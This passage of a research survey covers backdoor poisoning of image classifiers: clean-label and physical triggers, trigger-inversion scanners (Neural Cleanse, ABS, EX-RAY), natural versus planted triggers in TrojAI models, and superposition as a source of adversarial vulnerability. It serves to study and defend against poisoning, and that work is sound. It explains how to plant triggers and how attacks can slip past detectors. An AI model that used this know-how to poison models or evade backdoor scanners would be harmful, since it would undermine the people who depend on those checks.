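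Resemblance may still help an attacker who can alter only a few images. On 100 classes of full-size ImageNet photographs, Yang and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 59.23% with 460 altered images and 83.76% with 520, or 40% of the target class. Zeng and colleagues reported a similar rate for their Narcissus attack on Tiny-ImageNet after altering only 10% of the target class, although they used smaller pictures and tripled the trigger's strength at test time. But when Yang and colleagues tested Narcissus on the larger photographs, it reached only 10.25%. The evidence that resemblance helps therefore comes mainly from the original Narcissus results, while the evidence that an attacker can do without it includes a direct comparison with unpoisoned models.

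### Everyday objects as poisoning triggers

If a class already has a characteristic accessory, an attacker can use a similar object as the trigger. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories, such as sunglasses, hats and fake beards. They trained ResNet-50 models to recognise the volunteers and measured how often the models mistook one person wearing an accessory for a particular other person.

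The simplest attack adds correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses. For four of five pairs of people, this never worked, even when the added photographs made up 10% of the target person's images. For the fifth pair, it worked 81.5% of the time, but part of this effect came from an existing weakness, since the success rate was already 26.21% with no added photographs. Dao and colleagues believe the cause is that the target person wears eyeglasses shaped like the sunglasses in some training photographs. When they removed the training images with the strongest trigger-like features, the success rate fell drastically. This is better evidence for their explanation than the resemblance alone, and it shows that an object associated with a class can make the attack easier.

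A more elaborate attack does not show the object in the training images. It slightly alters photographs of the target person so that training on them moves the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on photographs of the other person in sunglasses, labeled as the target. Altering 10% of the target person's photographs by up to 16 steps gave success rates of 97.8% to 100% across the five pairs.

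The altered photographs contain features of the other person as well as of the sunglasses. To test for this, Dao and colleagues removed all genuine photographs of that person from the training set and gave the altered photographs that person's label. They allowed larger changes to the photographs than in the main experiments. A new model trained on this set recognised 75% of the genuine photographs, which it had never seen, and did not mistake any of 200 random celebrity photographs for that person. As in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, the model had learned to recognise a class from perturbations alone.

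The same method was much weaker when the trigger was a tennis ball beside a cat. In five tests, each with a different animal as the target class, a ResNet-18 classified the cat as that animal between 10.3% and 36.3% of the time. Dao and colleagues suggest this is because sunglasses cover the eyes, which a face-recognition model needs, whereas a ball leaves the cat in full view. A physical trigger can therefore succeed partly by hiding evidence for the correct class, as well as supplying evidence for the target.

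Ordinary objects also make imprecise triggers. After an attack that used a fake beard, similar-looking objects on the same person activated the backdoor about half the time. The system also mistook other people wearing the beard for the target in 12.5% of cases, which could lead users to discover the backdoor by accident.

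## Telling a planted trigger from a natural class feature

Someone who downloads a trained classifier usually has its weights and some test pictures, but not the training data. If a small patch sends almost every picture to one class, the cause may be an injected backdoor or a feature the model learned from clean data, called a natural backdoor. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) argues that users should discard a poisoned model but can keep using one with a natural backdoor if they take care, because some such weakness is inevitable when two classes look alike. A scanner that confuses the two kinds of backdoor would reject many sound models.

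### Scanning by trigger size

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), proposed a scanner that many later ones build on. They describe a planted trigger as a shortcut from every other class into the target class. Suppose an attacker has planted a sticker of 4 by 4 pixels for the class "dog". The smallest patch that sends all pictures to "dog" then cannot be larger than 16 pixels, because the sticker already does the job. More generally, Wang and colleagues expect that

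smallest trigger for the target class ≤ size of the planted trigger ≪ smallest trigger for any other class

The first relation holds for any planted trigger that works on all inputs. The second is an assumption about the other classes, and a small natural trigger violates it.

The scan has three steps:

1. Treat one class as the possible target and use trigger inversion to find the smallest patch that sends images of all other classes to it.
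2. Repeat the search for every class.
3. Flag any class whose patch is much smaller than the rest.

The third step needs a definition of "much smaller". As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index:

index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between the individual sizes and their median. Suppose the patches for a ten-class model have sizes of 9, 48, 50, 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 60 and 62. The median is 54.5, the MAD is 4 and the first class's index is 45.5 / 5.93, or 7.7. The usual cutoff is 2, so the scanner flags that class. It would also flag the class if its patch size were 40, since the index would be 2.4. Because the index is relative, a class that is only moderately easier to reach than the others can be flagged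 when the others have similar patch sizes.

An index above 2 does not establish a probability of more than 95% that the model has a backdoor, although *Towards A Critical Evaluation* interprets it that way. If the sizes for a clean model followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance. About one in five clean models with ten independent classes would then have at least one such class.

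The size of the patch that Neural Cleanse finds can help separate clean models from poisoned ones. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues ran it on 50 clean ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 in *Universal Soldier* (2023) and got no false alarms. Among 100 models with a planted patch of 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 pixels, it missed seven. The patches it found had an average size of about 52 for the clean models and 9 for the poisoned ones. But Neural Cleanse missed all 15 models with a planted trigger that changes from picture to picture.

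Xu and colleagues believe that the scanner missed some planted patches because the search found a feature of the class instead, such as the wings of an aeroplane. Similarly, in *Pick your Poison* (2023), the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed for CIFAR-10's "airplane" class looks like an aeroplane. A small class feature can therefore raise a false alarm in a clean model, and in a poisoned model the search may settle on a class feature and overlook the planted trigger.

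To avoid this, Xu and colleagues start the search from a targeted universal perturbation instead of a random pattern. Their version missed two of the 100 models with planted patches and none of the 15 with changing triggers. In one poisoned model, the trigger size was 4.49 for the target class and averaged 53.76 for the other classes. The method still relies on trigger size, so it would have the same difficulty with a clean model in which one class has an unusually small natural trigger.

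### Two blue octagons

Many such models appeared in TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers. In its contests, teams received hundreds of models and had to identify the poisoned ones. The models in the second round classified synthetic traffic signs, each a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle, pasted onto street scenes. In one clean model, two of the classes were blue octagons that differed only in the symbol. Liu and colleagues ran ABS, another scanner based on trigger inversion, on this model and found a small trigger that resembled the target class's symbol. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as poisoned.

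The same thing happens with photographs. A normally trained ImageNet model classified 78% of hummingbird pictures as "junco", another small bird, when Liu and colleagues put a 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner. The patch appears to show a junco's eye and beak.

According to Liu and colleagues, up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second round had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. A stricter size limit would not solve the problem, because the planted patches ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When they set ABS to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it raised more than 400 false alarms on the clean models.

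### Comparing the neurons

EX-RAY therefore ignores size and looks at which neurons a trigger uses. A natural trigger should work through the features that already distinguish the two classes, whereas a planted one should add something foreign. Given a trigger that moves pictures from a victim class to a target class, the method goes through these steps:

1. Choose a late layer and find the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes. Copying the activations of these neurons from target pictures to victim pictures must change the prediction to the target class, and copying them the other way must change it back.
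2. Find the smallest such set for victim pictures with and without the trigger.
3. Call the trigger natural if the two sets overlap enough.

Each set is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every neuron, where values in between mean a partial copy. With M₁ for the first mask and M₂ for the second, the overlap is

sum of min(M₁, M₂) / the smaller of (sum of M₁, sum of M₂)

For example, a layer of five neurons might have an M₁ of (0, 1, 1, 0, 0.5). If M₂ is (0, 1, 0.8, 0, 0), the overlap is 1.8 / 1.8, or 100%, and the trigger counts as natural. If M₂ is (1, 0, 0.2, 1, 0), the overlap is 0.2 / 2.2, or 9%, and the trigger counts as planted. Because the search for masks is partly random, EX-RAY also tests whether each mask works in place of the other, and classifies the trigger as natural if both do.

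Simply comparing activations does not work as well. Pictures with the trigger had activations farther from those of the target class in the clean octagon model (a distance of 0.74) than in a poisoned one (0.59), although one would expect a natural trigger to bring them closer. Copying in both directions also matters, since a trigger can work by suppressing the features of the victim class. On the patch triggers of the second round, a version that copied only from target pictures to victim pictures raised as many false alarms as the full method but found 157 poisoned models instead of 198.

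The table shows the effect of adding EX-RAY to ABS. Polygon triggers are small coloured patches, and filter triggers change the colours of the whole picture.

| Models | Poisoned models found by ABS | Found with EX-RAY added | False alarms from ABS | False alarms with EX-RAY added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons (276 poisoned, 552 clean) | 254 | 198 | 218 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters (276 poisoned, 552 clean) | 260 | 204 | 293 | 32 |
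| Round 3, polygons (252 poisoned, 504 clean) | 235 | 200 | 208 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters (252 poisoned, 504 clean) | 213 | 149 | 334 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons (143 poisoned, 504 clean) | 137 | 105 | 355 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters (361 poisoned, 504 clean) | 331 | 242 | 376 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches (7 poisoned, 17 clean) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but it also wrongly cleared as many as 30% of the poisoned models that ABS had found. It also improved results on the contest's hidden test models, where the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) rose from 0.74 to 0.89 in the second round and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the fourth.

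Whether adding EX-RAY to ABS is worthwhile depends on how common poisoned models are. Half of the models in the second round were poisoned, but the share among models people download is presumably much lower. If 100 of 10,000 models were poisoned, ABS alone would find 92 of them and raise about 3,900 false alarms at the rates in the table's first row, so about one alarm in 43 would be correct. ABS with EX-RAY would find 72 and raise about 340 false alarms, so about one in six would be correct.

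The test also depends on planted triggers differing from the target class's natural features. An attacker who computes a trigger from those features, as in Narcissus, might produce one that EX-RAY classifies as natural.

### Why the data alone cannot settle it

A defender who has the training set can search it for poisoned pictures, but Khaddaj and colleagues argue that this task has no general solution either. Besides the tennis ball example, they give one in which they tampered with the data but kept it plausible. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet's pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model's prediction towards "cat".

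Every altered picture shows a cat in a hat with the correct label, and an honest photographer could have contributed similar ones. If an attacker's data set and an honest one contained exactly the same pictures, any method that examines only the data would give the same result for both. To distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature, a defender has to assume something about honest data or about the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by these assumptions.

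| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean pictures form separate groups in the model's features | The attacker knows the defence and avoids the separation |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | The trigger is larger but still inconspicuous, like a hat |
| Poisoned pictures do not help the model classify clean ones | The labels are correct, as in some clean-label poisoning |
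| More clean pictures support each important feature than an attacker can alter | Useful features occur in only a few pictures |

Neural Cleanse belongs in the second row. The defences in the last row can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed, but in practice the model stays accurate only if that size is a small number of altered pictures.

### The strongest feature in the data

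Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. To define strength, they imagine training many models on random parts of the data. Let g(k) be the average output for pictures that have a certain feature when exactly k other pictures with the feature were in the training data. The output is the margin by which the model favours the picture's label. The strength of the feature is then

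s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the amount by which one more example raises the output.

Suppose models trained on 100 pictures with a red square have an average margin of 1.00 on other pictures with the square, and training on 101 raises this to 1.05. The strength of the square at k = 100 is then 0.05. For pictures with grass, the margin might rise from 3.000 to 3.001, a strength of 0.001. The models do better on the grass pictures, but the square is the stronger feature because adding one example of it raises the margin more.

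Strength in this sense is different from sensitivity. A model trained on many pictures of tennis balls may be highly sensitive to them, even though training on one more would change it almost not at all.

The success of the attack supports the assumption. Without poisoned pictures, the model should not assign the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g is high once all the poisoned pictures are in the training set. Suppose it rises from −5 to 5 over 500 pictures. The average rise is 0.02 per picture, so the strength must reach at least 0.02 at some point. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature is stronger, it would make an even better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for choosing the planted one over it.

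To find the strongest feature without knowing what it looks like, they estimate how much each training picture raises or lowers the model's output for every other picture. They then search for groups of pictures that strongly raise one another's outputs, discard the 10% of training pictures that appear most often in these groups, and train a new model on the rest. They prove that an exact search would return the poisoned pictures if the trigger is the strongest feature and the estimates are accurate enough. An exact search takes too long, so in practice they use an approximate one.

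Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 small ResNet-9 networks for each. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified 11% to 76% of pictures with the trigger. After the clean-up, they correctly classified 83% to 85%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by about two or three percentage points. An earlier defence based on the third assumption in the table, that poisoned pictures do not help with clean ones, did slightly better in six of the eight cases but worse in two clean-label attacks, where that assumption is weakest. In one of those two, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 71%, compared with 85% for the new method.

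### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

The assumption failed in one of the eight cases, in which 5% of the training pictures carried the trigger and a false label. Khaddaj and colleagues trained each network on a random half of the data, which contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures. These were enough for the networks to learn the trigger fully, so further examples made no difference. The trigger's strength was therefore close to zero, although the attack was very effective. A score based on estimated strength ranked a random poisoned picture above a random clean one only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, which contained about 750 poisoned pictures, the figure rose to 99.3%.

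Because g(0) is low and the final value is high, g must rise steeply somewhere, but the defender has to measure at the right place. The defender could try several sizes of training subset, although each requires training many more networks. A planted trigger that resembles the target class is also harder to identify. If clean models already respond to it, g(0) is no longer low and the poisoned pictures add less to the response.

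The method also cannot report that a data set is clean. It always discards the highest-scoring pictures, and in a clean data set these would be legitimate examples of some strong feature, perhaps a rare breed of dog. This is consistent with Khaddaj and colleagues' view that nothing in the data separates a trigger from a feature, but it means that their detector finds influential groups of pictures and the user has to work out who put them there.

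### Do natural weaknesses cause the false alarms?

The TrojAI evaluators knew the history of a large collection of models, so they could study false alarms directly. Reese and colleagues report their hypothesis that detectors raise more false alarms on clean models with more natural vulnerabilities, meaning features that someone could alter to cause errors without changing the true class.

They began with the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had called poisoned. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first 12 rounds and at most 3% in the other three, including the second round, which had two out of 72. The 40% that Liu and colleagues reported for that round is not directly comparable, because it describes the triggers that one kind of scanner found in a different set of models. Many natural triggers may fool one scanner without fooling most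 of the teams' best detectors.

The evaluators then compared the misjudged models with randomly selected clean models from the same round. In some rounds the misjudged models had gone through stronger adversarial training, which is surprising because the organisers had introduced adversarial training in the third round partly to suppress natural triggers. In the fifth round, half of the 36 misjudged models came from one of the 11 data sets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and Reese and colleagues do not claim that either causes the errors.

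In a second experiment, the evaluators looked for natural triggers in models from the eleventh round, which again classified traffic signs. They computed patches of three sizes, on the sign or in the background, for both clean and poisoned models. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it and imitated the planted triggers. Success rates were similar for clean and poisoned models, except that some small and medium patches on the sign worked unusually well on poisoned ones.

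Most of these exceptions were planted triggers that the search had recovered. The evaluators examined the small patches that worked on more than 80% of images in poisoned models. Where the attacker had also planted a trigger for the same victim class, 73% of the patches led to the same class as that trigger, and most of them looked like it. Once the evaluators removed these cases, clean and poisoned models looked alike, and no small patch on the sign worked on more than 80% of images, whereas the planted triggers were built to work almost every time.

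Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are weaker than planted triggers, and that these vulnerabilities did not distort the contest's results. The difference in strength does not hold for all models, since Tao and colleagues' natural patch for VGG-16 worked on 93.82% of images. The experiment also did not test the original hypothesis. Only one of the 108 clean models in the eleventh round was wrongly flagged by half of the teams, so there were almost no false alarms to compare with the strength of the natural triggers.

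The third part of the study proposes a score that could make the comparison possible. It measures how much a model's error rate on one class changes with a circumstance that should not matter:

score = (p − p′) / √[p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′)]

p and p′ are the error rates under two conditions, n and n′ are the numbers of pictures in each, and p\* is the error rate for the two conditions combined. If a model misclassifies 20 of 200 pictures taken in the morning and 800 of 2,000 taken at other times, the score is −8.4, far beyond what chance would produce.

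The evaluators applied it to a vision transformer that sorts satellite photographs into about 60 kinds of facility. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when they compared pictures taken between eight and nine o'clock with all others. They had searched many time windows for the largest difference, but the search alone can't explain a score that large. The cause is less certain, because the score treats time of day as independent of the other circumstances, and pictures taken at one hour may also come from particular regions. Reese and colleagues leave comparing such scores with detectors' false alarm rates to future work.

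### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A trigger that differs from the one the attacker used may still depend on the poisoning. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, showed that someone with a poisoned model can construct new triggers without knowing the original trigger or the training data. On a five-class ImageNet model, the attacker's trigger had a success rate of 72.6%, and the best alternative reached 89.2%. The alternatives often looked different from the original. In a model that distinguished pandas from aeroplanes, the attacker's patch was black and white like a panda, but two noisy patches that did not resemble it had higher success rates, 88.6% and 83.0% compared with 75.8%.

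The same procedure had little effect on clean classifiers, so Sun and colleagues attribute the alternative triggers to the poisoning. In a small user study, triggers that participants made with the method worked on 97% of images in poisoned models and 6% in clean ones. The five participants who used it identified poisoned models with 89% accuracy. These results suggest that poisoning makes triggers much easier to find, but the clean models may still have had natural triggers that the participants missed. They picked out suspicious patches by eye, which is a weaker search than the optimisation that found the junco patch.

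Repairing a model to remove the known trigger may leave other triggers that work. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested this in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), using ResNet-18s trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. After repair with two published methods, the original triggers succeeded 8% to 21% of the time, where chance is about 10%, but alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 87% of the time.

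Abad and colleagues explain this by a direction in the network's feature space, the average difference between the features of pictures with the planted trigger and those of the same pictures without it. In a poisoned model before repair, moving the features of clean pictures along this direction raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to almost 100%. Many pixel patterns can produce a similar shift, so training the model to ignore one of them does not necessarily block the others. On this view, a scanner can reveal a backdoor without recovering the attacker's exact pattern, and a repaired model may still be vulnerable after the known trigger stops working.

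The alternatives in the 2026 experiments are weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' patches because Abad and colleagues computed a new one for every image. This means they do not meet the definition of a trigger and resemble ordinary adversarial examples. Before repair, ordinary adversarial examples aimed at the target class succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for three of the four kinds of backdoor. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that success alone does not show that a perturbation uses the backdoor, so they steer theirs along the measured direction. But they give no results for the same search on clean models, so the 63% to 87% may partly reflect how easy it is to push any normally trained CIFAR-10 classifier into a chosen class.

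## How features stored in shared dimensions add to the sensitivity

The alternative triggers for a planted backdoor suggest that many different pixel patterns can push a network's features in the same direction. Overlap between features would make this easier. A layer with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more features than that if their directions are only roughly at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, which means that reading out one feature also picks up part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

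*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated in very small networks that features can share dimensions. This works because most features are absent from most inputs. A photograph seldom shows a zebra, a tennis ball and a page of text at once, so features that share dimensions rarely interfere with each other. However, an attacker can create combinations of features that ordinary inputs do not contain.

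### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover the original values. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

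To read out feature 1, one takes the dot product of the two stored numbers with that feature's direction. If every direction has length one, the overlap between two features is the cosine of the angle between them. The two neighbours of feature 1 are 72° away, with a cosine of 0.309, and the two features on the far side are 144° away, with a cosine of −0.809. Therefore

readout(1) = x₁ + 0.309x₂ − 0.809x₃ − 0.809x₄ + 0.309x₅

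where x₁ to x₅ are the original values. If the network stored the features separately, the readout would be x₁ alone.

The extra terms cause little error on ordinary inputs. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, 92% of inputs contain at most one feature. When only feature 3 is present, the readout of feature 1 is negative, and the network's last step replaces it with zero. When only feature 2 is present, with a value of 1, the readout is 0.309. The network can cancel this by subtracting a constant of about 0.31, but that also reduces the readout from 1 to 0.69 when feature 1 has a value of 1.

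Now suppose an attacker may change every input value by up to e. Raising features 1, 2 and 5 and lowering features 3 and 4 moves the readout by

e × (1 + 0.309 + 0.809 + 0.809 + 0.309) = 3.236e

compared with e for separate storage. With e = 0.1, the readout rises by 0.32 instead of 0.1, which is enough to overcome the constant. Small aligned changes add up here just as they do over the pixels of a linear classifier, and the shift is the same whatever else the input contains.

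The size of the effect depends on which changes the attacker can make. If features 3 and 4 are already absent and their values cannot go below zero, the attacker can only raise the other three, for a shift of 1.618e. If the limit is instead on the straight-line length of the whole change, sharing dimensions multiplies the largest possible shift by √2.5, or about 1.58. In general, when n features of length one are spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor is √(n/m), so it grows with the number of features per dimension.

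### Changing the amount of superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis argue that this mechanism is a major cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. They offer four lines of evidence, one theoretical and three experimental. The theoretical one is that superposition could explain six known facts about adversarial examples. For instance, perturbations would look like noise because they change many features that share dimensions with the target but are otherwise unrelated to it.

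In their first experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, varying how often each feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time. The networks stored more features when the features were rarer. Gorton and Lewis then attacked the networks by changing each input by 10% of the average input length, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks calculated from the known feature directions.

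The one exception was that vulnerability dipped when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, even though they then held more features than networks without superposition. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip, but suggest that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. If so, the number of features per dimension only partly determines how vulnerable a network is.

A weakness of this experiment is that making features rarer also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, because an input with fewer active features gives a perturbation fewer open paths through the network. The next experiment avoids the problem by comparing networks trained on equally sparse data. Adversarial training made the networks less vulnerable and reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks that Gorton and Lewis examined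 closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average after normal training as after adversarial training.

In these toy models, adversarial training reduces superposition. It is less clear how much of the robustness comes from this reduction, since adversarial training can change other things too. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than one would expect from their number of features per dimension.

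### Predicting the perturbation

If overlap creates the vulnerability, it should also determine which perturbations work. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right class is the one with the largest total. A network with two linear layers must compress the input into fewer numbers than there are classes, then calculate the logits from those numbers. Because the rule is known, the researchers could recompute the right class after each perturbation and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

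Let w(s) and w(t) be the weights for the logits of the original class s and the target class t, and let W be the matrix that compresses the input x to Wx. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that raises the target logit most relative to the original is proportional to

Wᵀ(w(t) − w(s))

The networks learned to store the evidence for each class c roughly along w(c). The best attack therefore also changes the evidence for a third class c, in proportion to w(c) · (w(t) − w(s)), even though the error doesn't involve c.

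In a two-dimensional example with w(s) = (1, 0) and w(t) = (0, 1), the difference w(t) − w(s) is (−1, 1). A third class stored at (0.71, 0.71) has no overlap with this difference, so the attacker does not change its evidence. If the class is stored at (0.71, −0.71) instead, the overlap is −1.41, and the attacker lowers its evidence sharply. The perturbation differs between the two cases even though the number of classes and dimensions is the same.

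Perturbations found by an ordinary gradient search matched the formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is expected, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network, and a gradient search would follow it whatever the source of the weakness. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the formula alone does not establish superposition as the cause.

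Changing the width of the network is a stronger test. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The table gives accuracy under attack as the number of classes per dimension rises.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
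| With 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Each step to the right also adds classes, which could make the task harder, but this cannot fully explain the differences in accuracy. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2% accuracy, while eight classes in two dimensions gave only 11.1%.

### Transfer between networks

Rotating all the stored directions together leaves their overlaps unchanged, and Stevinson and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best attack unchanged. Attacks should therefore transfer between networks that arrange their features in the same way. To test this, the researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data.

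When all the evidence values were independent, each network learned its own arrangement, and only 5% of attacks worked on another network. When the classes came in pairs that tended to occur together, 33% did. In the third data set, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours often occurred together. The networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks worked on another network.

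Correlations between features in the data constrain how a network arranges them, and the arrangement determines whether an attack developed on a surrogate model will work on other models. The evidence for the full link from correlations to transfer comes from the artificial task.

### What happens in image classifiers

Many ordinary classifiers have more classes than dimensions in their last hidden layer. ResNet-18, for example, calculates 1,000 ImageNet logits from 512 features, so its class directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Stevinson and colleagues controlled how many dimensions the classes shared by adding a narrow layer just before the logits of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

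For each attack, the last column of the table compares the logit changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions with the effect of the perturbation's pixels on each logit, leaving out the original and target classes. For instance, an attack that changed a classification from truck to car also lowered the horse logit and raised the ship logit, as predicted from the overlaps.

| Width of the layer | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual changes |
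|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The correlation falls as the layer widens, as the theory predicts. It also fell in a ResNet-50, where clean accuracy hardly changed. But part of this pattern follows from geometry. If a network calculates ten logits from two numbers, raising one logit has to move most of the others. A high correlation therefore shows which logits an attack disturbs, but not that the overlap made the attack easier.

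The middle column is more relevant here. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions cut the average overlap by four fifths but raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 percentage points. In the artificial task, removing the overlap had eliminated attacks. Stevinson and colleagues use the flat column to argue that too little capacity is not the only cause of vulnerability. The column also suggests that overlap between class directions in the last layer is not the main weakness of these networks. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, but this experiment did not measure it.

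Features can also come to share dimensions in a network without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the activations varied mainly along 6 directions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

### Looking inside with sparse autoencoders

The directions of features in a trained network's earlier layers are not known, so researchers have to estimate them. Gorton and Lewis did this for four ResNet18s trained on ImageNet, one normally and three adversarially at different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of each network and used the reconstruction error as an indirect measure of superposition, reasoning that a representation with more features in superposition should be harder to reconstruct from a few active features. The more robust networks had lower errors at the same number of active features.

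This fourth line of evidence is more limited than the toy experiments because it tests only one direction of causation. Adversarial training changed the estimated superposition, but Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network and observe the effect on robustness. They say they know of no other reason for the lower error, but one possibility is that a robust network's activations vary mainly along a few directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap.

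They also counted active autoencoder features. In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 on average, images altered by a strong, many-step attack activated 351, and images altered by a weaker one-step attack activated 128. The count of 351 fits the idea that an attacker nudges many features at once. But the autoencoder was trained on clean images, and Gorton and Lewis do not report how many features random noise of the same strength would activate.

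Stevinson and colleagues did include random noise in a preliminary study of CLIP. They collected 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images, and used existing autoencoders that represent 768 activations with a few of 49,152 features. They first checked whether the attacks still worked after this step. With an autoencoder in place at layer 2, 5 or 8, CLIP still classified 99% of the original images correctly and at most 2% of the attacked ones. At layer 11, the figures were 86% and 11%.

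The autoencoder features therefore retain most of what makes the attack work, at least in the earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues also charted how many features the original, attacked and noisy images activated, and how much those features overlapped. They offer the charts as a starting point for later work and do not conclude from them that the attacks exploit interference.

### Which features adversarial training removes

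Gorton and Lewis show that adversarial training reduces superposition in toy models, but do not explain why. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the ones that a small perturbation can reverse. With fewer features to store, the network needs less superposition.

Elimadi used the same kind of toy network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and a data set whose robust and non-robust features were known in advance. He multiplied the values of 30 randomly chosen "robust" features by 6.0 and the values of the other 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The normally trained network dropped no features at the two highest levels, 88% and 90%.

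The match is exact, but the design makes it likely. At 90% sparsity, an average input contains three robust features with values near 5.7, which gives it a length of about 9.5. The attacker may change an input by a tenth of that length, or about 0.95. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can be several times larger than the feature. Dropping a non-robust feature also adds little to the squared error, at most 0.04, compared with up to 36 for a robust feature.

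"Non-robust" also has a narrower meaning here than in Ilyas and colleagues' work, where non-robust features predict a class. Elimadi's network only reconstructs its input and has no classes to predict, so Elimadi counts a feature as non-robust when its values are small, which he acknowledges is an approximation. He also reports that the dropped features overlapped more with other features than the retained ones did. This is weak evidence, because a dropped feature has a stored length of less than 0.01, and its direction means little once it has been scaled up for comparison.

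A follow-up by Elimadi, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), tested GPT-2 Small, a real language model but a small and old one. Elimadi continued its training with and without attacks on the numbers that represent its tokens. The adversarially trained version had a 2.65% lower autoencoder error. When choosing between two names to complete a sentence, it activated 1,196 autoencoder features, compared with 1,612 for the other version.

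Those results agree with the proposed explanation, but they do not show that the missing features are non-robust. Adversarial training also concentrated the variation in GPT-2's activations in fewer directions, which Elimadi treats as further evidence of a simpler representation. That concentration could instead explain a lower autoencoder error, so the error alone cannot establish that features overlap less.

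### When robust networks use more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce the number of features. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share p of the total activation and counted

effective features = exp(−Σ p ln p), summed over all features

Four features with equal shares of the activation count as 4, but if one has 97% and the others have 1% each, they count as 1.2. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

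On simple image tasks with two classes, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of effective features. With ten classes, the number could fall by up to 60%. It tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew to as much as four times its original size. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, but a network without it has to drop some.

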